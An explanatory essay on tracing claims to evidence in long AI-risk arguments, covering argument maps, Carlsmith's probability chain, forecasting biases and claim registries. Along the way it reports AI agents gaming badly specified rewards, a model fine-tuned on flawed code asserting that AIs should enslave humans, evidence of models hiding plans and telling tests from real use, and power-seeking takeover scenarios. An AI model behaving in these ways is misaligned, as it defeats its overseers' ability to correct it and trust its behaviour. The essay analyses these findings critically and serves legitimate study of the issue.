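# Tracing claims to evidence in long arguments about AI risk

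## Why long arguments about AI risk are hard to check

Researchers, philosophers and company executives disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control and do lasting damage to humanity. Most of the well-known arguments are long. They move from how developers train AI systems to the goals those systems may pick up in training, and then to what a capable system could do in pursuit of those goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) splits a common version into four steps: some AI systems will become capable enough to threaten humanity; some of these will have goals at odds with human goals; some of those will seek power to reach their goals; and this will permanently disempower people, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a similar argument from six premises.

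Arguments that the danger is imaginary also have many parts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) identifies nine premises in the investor Marc Andreessen's case that fears about AI are unfounded speculation. Six are implicit, including the premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. Andreessen's explicit rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof applies only if that premise is true, but he never states it, so a reader has no sentence to dispute.

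The steps are also supported in different ways. Hadshar found plenty of experiments supporting the claim that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but mostly conceptual arguments for the claim that they will seek power. Someone qualified to judge the experiments may not be qualified to judge the philosophy.

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, and a premise is a claim that an argument uses to reach its conclusion. A claim's provenance is the chain from it back to the observation or statement it came from. An inference step is the reasoning that leads from the content of a source to the claim. A claim is load-bearing if its failure would noticeably change the argument's conclusion. A crux is a question whose answer would shift a person's view on the main dispute, so two people reading the same argument can have different cruxes.

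People have built several tools to make checking easier. An argument map is a diagram showing which claims support or oppose which others. A claim registry lists each claim with an identifier, a wording, a status and links to its evidence. An evidence index instead lists sources and records which claims each one supports, qualifies or contradicts. A living review is a literature review whose authors update it as new studies appear.

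### Four ways support can fail

One short claim from the middle of the argument is that training can give a model goals its developers did not intend. Developers score a modern AI model's behaviour on many examples and adjust the model until the scores are good, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, so what it ends up pursuing may differ from what they had in mind. Hadshar describes a real case in which an OpenAI agent earned points for hitting targets along the course of a boat race. It learned to circle, crashing and catching fire, and never finished. In another experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. So the claim has decent evidence, at least for simple systems, but writers can still support it badly.

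There may be no source at all. For decades people have told a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The network did splendidly until somebody noticed that the photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. It had learned the weather. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, used the story as a warning, while admitting that he had never tracked down an original source. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, went looking for one. Gwern and several others searched for more than half a decade and found only secondary sources citing each other. The versions disagree, too: in some the giveaway is the weather, in others the angle of the shadows or the way somebody developed the film. Gwern's best guess is that the story grew out of a speculative question at a conference in the 1960s. None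 of this makes the claim about training false. (A network that sorts photographs hardly has goals anyway, so the story would be weak support even if it were true.)

Sometimes the source exists but does not support the claim. In 2023 a story spread that an AI-powered US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation because the operator kept it from destroying missile sites. The story came from a talk by Tucker Hamilton, an Air Force colonel. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and that there had been no simulation, only a thought experiment from outside the military, as Full Fact reported in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023).

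In careful work the mismatch between claim and evidence is smaller and harder to see. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, then asked it questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned (some asserted that AIs should enslave humans), compared with none of the original model's. The experiment shows that training can produce harmful behaviour nobody intended, which is easily mistaken for evidence of unintended goals. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "non-goal-directed" and contrast it with cases in which a model pursues the wrong goal, so anyone who cites the experiment for unintended goals is adding a claim the paper doesn't make.

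An out-of-date source is easier to miss, because it may match the claim word for word. Hadshar wrote in October 2023 that there were "no public empirical examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems", and that examples of models learning the wrong goal were sparse and open to interpretation. A writer who repeats either statement as current in late 2026 is relying on a search that ended three years ago. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the research for policymakers, describes growing experimental evidence of deceptive abilities, including models that can tell a test from real use and models that learn to hide their plans to cheat. It is arguable whether any of this counts as power-seeking, so Hadshar's first statement may or may not still be true, and a reader can't tell which from her paper alone.

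A conclusion may also not follow from its source, even when the source is real, accurate and recent. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) grants that training will sometimes leave systems with unintended goals, but he points out that this concedes little, since a system that cares slightly too much about humans drinking green tea is already misaligned. The argument for catastrophe requires many intelligent agents to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power is useful for an agent's goals does not show that the agent would pursue it that far. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In his view, no known example of a model learning the wrong goal comes close to the degree required.

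Thorstad's own case contains an inference that deserves the same scrutiny. To show that language models grasp goals better than the key-collecting agent did, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer is some evidence of what it would do, but not strong evidence, and Betley and colleagues got very different answers from the same model after training it further on flawed code.

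*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) raises a similar doubt about research on "scheming", where an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. The paper argues that many claims in this research rely on anecdotes, as claims about apes using language did in the 1960s and 1970s. It does not conclude that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

The reader has to judge the reasoning in a dispute of this sort, because opening the source will not settle it. The largest inference is from the behaviour of today's systems to a future loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the evidence still insufficient to say whether and how that behaviour would scale into loss of control.

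How much any of these failures matters depends on whether the argument needs the claim. In *Epistemic Legibility*, Van Nostrand (2022) suggests asking whether the writer would change their mind if the point turned out to be false. If so, the point is evidence. If the writer would just mention other cases, it is only an example. The tank story is an example, because the argument for AI risk is no weaker without it. Hadshar's argument, however, does need the step from "some unintended goals" to "goals that lead to a bid for power", and fails without it. Van Nostrand, who checks nonfiction books claim by claim on her blog, admits that she used to spend too much effort disproving examples.

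Hadshar interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptics. Several told her that experiments made up only a small part of their reasons for concern about AI risk. One put the split at 60% conceptual argument and 40% experiment, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit". Checking every citation to an experiment would leave most of those reasons unexamined.

### Easy to check, and right

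Van Nostrand uses "epistemic legibility" to mean how easy a work is to check. In a legible work, a reader can find the claims the conclusion depends on and see how to test them. She insists that legibility is separate from correctness. Her example is a claim that gives an exact figure for English GDP in 1700 and names the tax records and method behind it. The claim is very legible but almost certainly wrong, since she produced the number by banging on her keyboard. "Historically, England was rich" may well be true, but it gives a critic nothing to look up.

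Her real cases follow the same pattern. She thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is badly wrong, but Dweck described her experiments so fully that critics could object to the exact words the children heard. By contrast, health agencies said early in the covid pandemic that the virus could not be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns, but they gave no source. One researcher spent dozens to hundreds of hours tracing the number, which probably came from studies of tuberculosis.

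Legibility is also easy to fake. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that cite rigorous sources for the number of neurotransmitters in the brain, then go vague about what the pill does to them. Someone writing about AI can do the same without intending to deceive, by citing many sources for facts nobody disputes and none for the step the conclusion depends on. Loosely defined terms also make claims hard to check. Van Nostrand got stuck checking the date of the first walled state in a history of early states because the author had not yet defined "state". Similarly, Thorstad notes that some writers apply "misaligned" to a system's goals and others to its behaviour. The Betley experiment could therefore confirm a claim under one definition but fail to address it under the other.

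In *Reasoning Transparency*, a guide for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) says readers should be able to answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" He mainly advises writers to open with a summary that links to the fuller case, mark which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. He complains that some scientific papers cite an entire book for a specific claim without giving a page number.

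Thoroughness and precision have drawbacks. Muehlhauser's model of thoroughness is a malaria charity review with 125 endnotes, but he thinks most analysts should not go that far. Van Nostrand adds that precise writing is often dull, and that demanding precision can lead people to drop a new idea before anyone has worked it out.

### Judgement that nobody can write down

In *Limits to Legibility*, Kulveit replies to Van Nostrand that some sound judgement cannot be spelled out. His analogy is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part of it searches through possible sequences of moves, and it could display those sequences as an argument. The other part is a neural network whose output works like a feeling about how promising a position is. That feeling comes from a huge number of past games, in a way nobody can easily explain. Kulveit thinks human expertise is often like this.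 Experts reach a conclusion in a way others can't see, then produce a presentable argument for it. In such cases, refuting the argument doesn't change the expert's mind, because the conclusion never depended on it.

He expects that too strong a norm of legibility would encourage people to manufacture justifications. It would make experts worse at their work, as a Go master would play worse by choosing only the moves that are easiest to justify. It would also lead people to abandon good judgements for bad reasons. In a dialogue he invents, someone doubts, from experience with about a hundred people, that a productivity system will suit a certain person. Pressed for reasons, the doubter instead cites some research half-remembered from Twitter, and gives in on hearing that the studies are weak.

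Kulveit believes some of the main points of disagreement about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) are of this kind. When Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another veteran of the field, disagree, the difference is often one of "taste". A newcomer has as much trouble judging between them as a Go novice would have judging between two grandmasters arguing over a board.

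Van Nostrand accepts "gut feeling" as a valid basis for a belief if the writer labels it, and Muehlhauser's list of acceptable kinds of support includes a general intuition about how the world works. Kulveit similarly suggests describing the experience behind an intuition and how often it has been right. In a better version of his dialogue, the doubter mentions the hundred people and adds that similar feelings had proved correct more than half the time.

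A Go master's intuition has earned trust over thousands of games with a clear winner. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting whether advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and Kulveit himself remarks that one cannot settle the matter by having the two grandmasters play each other. Such intuitions therefore deserve less weight than the analogy suggests, but they are not worthless, and a map that leaves them out will misrepresent why people believe what they do.

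### Understanding, accuracy and changed minds

A tool for laying out arguments could help readers in several ways. They might understand the argument better, so that they can name its premises, identify the ones its conclusion most depends on, and work out what follows if one is false. They might make better judgments, by noticing when a citation does not support its claim or by making more accurate forecasts. Or they might change their conclusion and decide that the danger is larger or smaller than they had thought. Carlsmith hoped mainly to improve understanding, and wanted to lay out the arguments for productive debate more than to persuade readers of a particular probability.

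A changed mind is the easiest of these to measure, since it takes only a question before and a question after, but it is also the least informative. The doubter in Kulveit's dialogue changed his mind and probably ended up further from the truth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested, and such a shift would look the same whether the suggestions were good or bad. It would also be a mistake to treat an unchanged mind as a sign of poor reasoning, since a reader who learns that the tank story is a legend may reasonably keep the same view of AI risk.

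No one can yet check the final conclusion either. Between 2021 and 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%, and it is too early to tell which figure was more accurate. Researchers who want to measure accuracy therefore have to ask questions with known answers, such as whether a passage supports a claim, or questions about the near future. They can only assume that skill on these questions carries over to estimating the risk of catastrophe.

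## How argument maps and probability trees lay out an argument

A probability tree, unlike an argument map, puts numbers on an argument. It breaks one forecast into branches or steps, each with its own probability, which the author combines into a single figure. Both tools require someone to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. A bad decision can hide a weak point in either one, and in a tree it can also change the final figure.

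### Drawing a map

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, describe a typical set of conventions, which they taught in a seminar at Princeton. The mapper writes each claim as a sentence in its own box, with the main conclusion at the top. Reasons go below a green bracket labelled "because", and objections go below a red one labelled "however". Two claims share a green bracket if neither supports the conclusion unless the other is plausible too. A claim that would support the conclusion by itself gets its own bracket. A dashed border marks a premise the argument requires but the author never stated, and a thicker line marks a stronger reason.

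Here is part of the argument for AI risk in that form, with indentation in place of the brackets. The material comes from Thorstad, who sets out the argument to criticise it.

- Some AI systems will seek power over people in ways that do great harm.
  - Because (all three together):
    - Developers will deploy systems with goals they did not intend.
      - Because: developers often reward the wrong thing.
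      - Because: a goal that works well in training can go wrong elsewhere.
      - However: language models understand what people mean, so a badly specified goal need not lead them astray.
    - Power is useful for a wide range of goals.
    - (Unstated) Systems that would benefit from power will pursue it even at great cost to people.

The map shows the two reasons for expecting unintended goals separately because each has its own evidence. Researchers rewarded one agent for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then kept chopping as fast as it could in new places until it had deforested them. If the tomato result turned out to be a fluke, the tree result would still be some evidence for unintended goals. By contrast, the three claims under the main conclusion support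 it only when taken together.

Unstated premises are the hardest to find. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of "instrumental convergence" holds that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims, calling the first Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. To show that the second doesn't follow from the first, he remarks that he doesn't rob banks, though money would help him. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and also words as a claim about "a wide range of intelligent agents".

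A defender could object that his wording in the dashed box, "a wide range of intelligent agents", claims more than the argument needs and so makes it easier to attack. Carlsmith claims only that *some* deployed systems will seek power, and that the effects will add up to disempowerment "in aggregate". A few very ambitious systems might be enough, or many that each take a little power. Cullen and colleagues call the claims a mapper adds "charitable assumptions", which suggests that the mapper should look for the weakest claim that would make the step work. People can reasonably disagree about which claim that is, so a map is partly an interpretation of the text.

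### Where the notation came from

Cullen and colleagues trace argument diagrams to the teaching of logic in the nineteenth century. In 1913 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for charting all the evidence in a trial. He drew squares for testimony and circles for circumstantial evidence, with lines running to the facts they tended to prove. He labeled each symbol only with a number and explained the numbers in a separate list. The charts were hard to read, and few lawyers adopted them.

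The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin focused on the parts of a single argument. His example in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) is the claim that a man called Harry is a British subject, supported by the fact that he was born in Bermuda. Toulmin calls this fact "data". A "warrant", that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, connects the data to the claim, and the nationality laws provide "backing" for the warrant. A qualifier ("presumably") shows how firmly the conclusion follows, and a rebuttal lists exceptions, such as having two foreign parents. Writing out the warrant as a claim lets a critic dispute the inference directly.

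In 1998 Robert Horn and his colleagues mapped a whole debate, over the question "Can computers think?" Their seven posters cover roughly 800 claims and rebuttals, starting from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. A map like this has no single conclusion and no single author, so it can show where people have answered one another but not what any one of them would conclude. People have since mapped arguments about AI doom, most recently in 2026.

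Engineers developed similar diagrams for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. One common notation has three kinds of node: claims, arguments and evidence. The argument node explains why the items below it are enough to establish the claim above it. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help a novice make a chemical weapon, and offer poor test scores as evidence. The argument node would have to add that the testers got the model's best performance. A critic would probably challenge that point first, because some models can tell a test from real use. Goal Structuring Notation, a rival notation, uses "goals" for claims and "solutions" for evidence, and has extra symbols for context and assumptions.

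### Carlsmith's six premises

These diagrams don't require anyone to say how likely a claim is. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of the six premises of his argument, on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people.

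| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
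| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This is a tree with one long branch. At each step the premise either holds, and the argument continues, or fails, and this route to catastrophe ends. Carlsmith gives his reasons at each step. He leaves a 20% chance that incentives are weak, because collections of specialised programs might do most tasks without any system that plans. He settles on 40% for the difficulty of alignment partly because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than losing control of the world.

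He treats the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like that.

When Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to 10% in May 2022, he added a note to the paper but gave no new figures for the premises. He may have doubled his probability that alignment is hard, from 40% to 80%, or he may have raised both of his 40% figures to about 57%. Those would be quite different changes of mind, and readers can't tell from the note which premises he reconsidered or why.

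Each probability also applies only to the exact wording of its premise. Hadshar matches Carlsmith's premises to the claims in her own review and warns that they are closely related but not identical. Carlsmith's 65% is for a premise about power-seeking that specifies a trillion dollars of damage. Hadshar's claim about power-seeking doesn't include that condition, so the 65% doesn't apply to it. Thorstad restates the premises without the condition that the earlier ones are true. This matters little when discussing the reasoning, but anyone who assigned probabilities to his version and multiplied them could get the wrong answer.

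### Which premise matters most

Every premise is load-bearing here, since the product is zero if any of them is certainly false. They are also equally sensitive, in one sense. Call the total P and the six probabilities p₁ to p₆:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Halving any one of the six halves P. Cutting one of them by a tenth takes the total from 5.1% to 4.6%, whether the premise started at 95% or at 40%. (An equal change in percentage *points* is another matter. Ten points is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%, so it does more to the lower figure.)

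The premises to investigate are those whose probabilities could plausibly change a lot. Suppose a reader thinks the probability of strong incentives is between 70% and 90%, and the probability that alignment is hard is between 20% and 80%. With everything else at Carlsmith's values, the range for incentives moves the total only from 4.5% to 5.8%, while the range for alignment moves it from 2.6% to 10.3%. Even perfect information about incentives would therefore be worth much less than perfect information about alignment.

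Raising a premise that is already high also changes the total little. If permanent disempowerment were certain to be a catastrophe, the total would be 5.4%. The first premise, that such systems will be feasible by 2070, has a bit more room to rise, and a reader in late 2026 may well think 65% is too low. Replacing it with 100% gives 7.9%, assuming the later probabilities stay the same. They might not if the systems arrive early and leave less time to prepare.

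The same arithmetic can show where two people disagree most. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks catastrophe is likely, reviewed the paper in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His off-the-cuff figures for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, about 13 times Carlsmith's answer. Their difference over alignment (90% against Carlsmith's 40%) accounts for a factor of 2.25, and their difference over disempowerment (95% against 40%) for nearly 2.4. Together these two premises make Soares's total more than five times higher, while the other four combined make it only 2.5 times higher. The two men would therefore do better to discuss alignment and disempowerment than timelines.

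Changing all the premises at once has a much larger effect. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Moderate changes are enough to produce that range. Six premises at 61% each give roughly his 5%, while six at 46% give about 1% and six at 86% give about 40%. He also drew values at random from each range, which narrowed the spread somewhat, but he notes that this misses some of the correlations between premises. Someone who is pessimistic about one premise is often pessimistic about the rest, so the extremes are more plausible than random draws suggest. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

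### Long chains and low answers

Some critics object to multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps at all. Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who thought Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures, his chance of passing the last two was then 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 74%, and he won the nomination.

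Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. When people judge a later stage, they fail to assume that the earlier ones have already gone well. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer probabilities near the middle. For Trump to have a 74% chance of passing two stages, the probabilities for each must be something like 80% and 90%, and few forecasters would have given figures that high in advance. If people never give a stage more than 80%, any outcome split into ten stages gets a probability below 11%.

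One surprising election is weak evidence for a general fallacy, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry, *Multiple stage fallacy*, makes a more careful argument than Yudkowsky does. It accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. The error it identifies is in the probabilities Silver's figures implied for the last two stages once Trump had passed the first four.

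Yudkowsky's most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there broke questions into stages all the time. Though only a recollection, this counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

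Soares thinks Carlsmith's 5% may be mostly a product of the method. If people give each step a "reasonably uncertain" probability of around a half, multiplying n steps gives about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That comes to 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them.

The evidence on whether splitting an argument into more premises lowers its final probability is inconclusive. Carlsmith wrote a three-premise version of his six-premise argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Halving the number of premises made almost no difference, but he had deliberately tried to keep his versions consistent. Soares got 77% from the three premises and 69% from the six, a modest drop in the direction he predicted, but this is one person's result, and he already believed in the effect.

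The largest gap comes from superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, who gave a probability for each premise and another for all six together. As Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, their overall figure was 1%, but multiplying their median answers to the six premises gives only about 0.2%. Some or all of this fivefold gap could come from multiplying medians rather than from the format, because a product of medians need not match what any individual believes. Suppose three forecasters assign two premises 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The medians multiply to 4%, but the median of the forecasters' own products is 18%. A better test of the format would randomly assign people to a long or a short version of the same argument.

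Carlsmith's main reply to Soares is that some arguments require more separate things to be true than others. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, which it would be silly not to break up. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe involves at least two separate claims, that advanced AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result. He thinks there is probably a third, because people can be unsure how difficult alignment is for reasons unrelated to timing. Combining steps can hide how much has to go wrong. People also mistakenly judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, which is a good reason to examine the parts.

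### Steps with a common cause

Estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened is hard. An invented version of the Trump case shows how much it can matter. Suppose that in 2015 there was a 10% chance that he was an unusually strong candidate, who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and a 90% chance that he was an ordinary one, who would pass each with 45%. Taken alone, each stage has a 49.5% chance of success, and multiplying six of these together gives 1.5%. The correct answer is 6%, because the same unknown fact, how strong a candidate he is, affects all six stages. After four successes, the chance that he is a strong candidate has risen from 10% to 64%, and his chance of passing both remaining stages is 59% rather than 25%.

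A forecaster has to imagine being surprised four times and then work out what they would believe. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds far less when they imagine a surprise than when one happens. One commenter made the same point about Kaufman's estimate. If cryonics got through its early steps, the most likely explanation might be that it had become big and successful, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step.

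Dependence between steps can also make the product of their probabilities too high. A trillion-dollar disaster caused by AI might frighten governments into banning the systems responsible, which would make disempowerment less likely than it had seemed before the disaster. Carlsmith thinks an AI that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares expects little from such warnings. He points to covid, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and bets that the world still won't stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also doubts there will be many warnings, because he thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with that last point and was considering changing his probability of disempowerment because of it.

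Carlsmith suggests that when one factor influences several steps, the author should make it a premise in its own right. A Bayesian network does this more generally. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The probability of any complete outcome is then the product of one entry from each table:

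P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter from a thesis on automatically extracting such networks from text, explains them using the example of wet grass in a garden. Rain or a sprinkler can wet the grass, and rain also affects whether anyone turns the sprinkler on. In the chapter's table, the probability that the grass is wet is 99% with both rain and the sprinkler, 80% with rain alone, 90% with the sprinkler alone and 1% with neither. In a network for AI risk, the quality of governments' response could have arrows to both large-scale damage and disempowerment, so that a bad response would raise the chance of both.

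A network solves the arithmetic but requires more judgments. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and for AI risk nearly all of them would be guesses. Some of the network's arrows may also be wrong. A critic can at least go through a six-step chain in an afternoon.

### Listing the ways it could happen

Long lists can push estimates up as well. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. They give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover exactly the same deaths. In the theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

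s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s, the "support", is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each. If "natural causes" has a support of 6 and the alternative has 4, the judged probability is 60%. Spelling out the diseases might raise the 6 to 9, and the answer to 69%, without the person having learned anything.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether participants had taken a detailed list as a hint that the researchers thought the listed causes were likely. Each participant looked at the final digit of his or her own phone number and guessed what share of couples have that many children. A random digit gave no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

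Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians short descriptions of patients and found that the physicians tended to neglect possibilities nobody had spelled out. In another experiment, 32 men with experience planning searches estimated the chance that a lost person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person might have left gave higher estimates than those who first considered scenarios in which the person was still inside.

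The theory does not fit every result. It predicts that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities will add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Where a longer list does reliably raise an estimate, the higher estimate may be more accurate. A physician who has forgotten a disease will give it too little weight, and listing it is a sensible remedy.

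For AI risk, the effect matters when a writer lists separate routes to disaster. If there are five independent routes and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 5%. A writer who gives every route at least 10%, because anything lower sounds complacent, will get a total of at least 41% however unlikely the individual routes are. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. The routes may also overlap. If all five depend on the same alignment failure, which has a 10% chance, the total can't be more than 10%.

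Carlsmith's chain is also a list of this kind, because each of its six premises, if false, is a way for humanity to avoid catastrophe. Tversky and Koehler found that spelling out the alternatives to a hypothesis lowers its judged probability, so one would expect readers of the six-step version to be less worried than readers of a single question about catastrophe. Carlsmith also wrote a "positive" version, in which each line is a reason things might turn out well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares was unimpressed, because the positive version gives the same list with the same numbers subtracted from one.

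Soares wanted a chain of conditions for survival. His example, with figures offered only as an illustration, has three: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent, safety-minded research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, for instance if timelines are short but the problem is easy. Together, the 22.5% and Carlsmith's own 5% chance of catastrophe leave more than 70% of the probability in futures that fit neither chain. The total risk estimate depends mostly on how an author divides those futures between survival and catastrophe.

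## How claim registries and evidence indexes tie claims to sources

A claim registry can record the new probability of each premise and the reason for the change, both of which Carlsmith's 2022 note left out. Each claim gets its own entry, so people can cite, dispute or revise it without rereading the document it came from. KBase, a data platform for biologists, keeps a register like this for its research projects. KBase's *Claims* says that every entry should preserve the claim's evidence, provenance, confidence and caveats, and that users should treat a low-confidence claim as a starting point for a hypothesis rather than a settled fact.

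### One entry in full

In August 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the AI company Anthropic published tests of how well language models reason about questions that no experiment or proof can settle (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). They argue that AI training depends heavily on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models are "typically worse at tasks that cannot be empirically or mathematically verified." Reducing the risks of advanced AI involves many such tasks, so they argue that making models better at them could be particularly valuable.

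The quoted sentence makes two claims, joined by "therefore": that models are worse at these tasks (CR-1) and that their training is the reason (CR-2). Each needs its own entry because someone could accept the first and reject the second.

Some evidence for CR-2 comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), another paper by much of the same group. It presents 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and a range of language models scored each critique from 0 to 1. For any two critiques of the same text, a model's error was zero if it ranked them in the same order as the main expert, and otherwise it was the gap between the expert's two scores. Random guessing gave an average error of 0.173, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, got 0.080.

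They also compared ten pairs of models with and without "thinking", the extended reasoning that many recent models do before answering. Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. The largest difference was 0.015, which is small given the uncertainty in the scores.

Here is an entry for CR-2. The identifiers, status and review date are invented for the example.

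| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CR-2 |
| Exact wording | Language models are worse at tasks nobody can verify because their training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback. |
| Where it appears | The August 2026 post by Cooper and colleagues |
| Type of claim | Causal, about current models |
| Source | The dataset paper by Cooper and colleagues, comparison of ten pairs of models |
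| Supporting quotation | Thinking "sometimes helps and sometimes hurts performance" |
| Relation of source to claim | Partly supports |
| Inference step | Developers train thinking mainly on maths and coding. It adds little when models judge arguments. So skill learned from checkable tasks carries over poorly, and a lack of feedback explains the weakness. |
| Premises it depends on | CR-1. Also M-1: thinking greatly improves the same models at maths and coding. Also E-1: the experts' scores are a fair measure of how good an argument is. |
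| Alternatives considered | The models without thinking also wrote out some reasoning before scoring, which may have left little to gain. Noisy scores may hide a real benefit. |
| Status | Provisional |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or when someone repeats the comparison on newer models |

The sort of evidence a checker should look for depends on the type of claim. For instance, a causal claim needs a comparison, and a forecast needs a date after which someone can check whether it came true.

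The entry quotes the dataset paper's result, which is evidence. The paper also contains a sentence that states CR-2 nearly word for word. It explains why thinking didn't help by saying that developers train it on problems with easily checked answers and that the benefit doesn't generalise. The entry leaves this sentence out because Cooper and colleagues call the explanation their "best guess".

A source can also relate to a claim in more than one way. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3, which generates a chain of thought before answering, had an error of 0.094. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released the same month and which does not generate one, had an error of 0.127. This is some evidence against CR-2, but "gives context" is probably a fairer label than "contradicts" because the two models also differ in other ways.

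The fields for the inference step and its premises record what an ordinary citation leaves out. For example, M-1 is widely believed, but the dataset paper doesn't test it on these ten pairs, so a critic can see where to challenge the argument. The first alternative also matters, because Cooper and colleagues found that showing a model a few examples could get it to reason much more thoroughly and avoid some of its mistakes, and they believe longer reasoning can raise scores. If they are right, the small effect of thinking is evidence about how developers train it, and much weaker evidence about whether reasoning helps with such questions.

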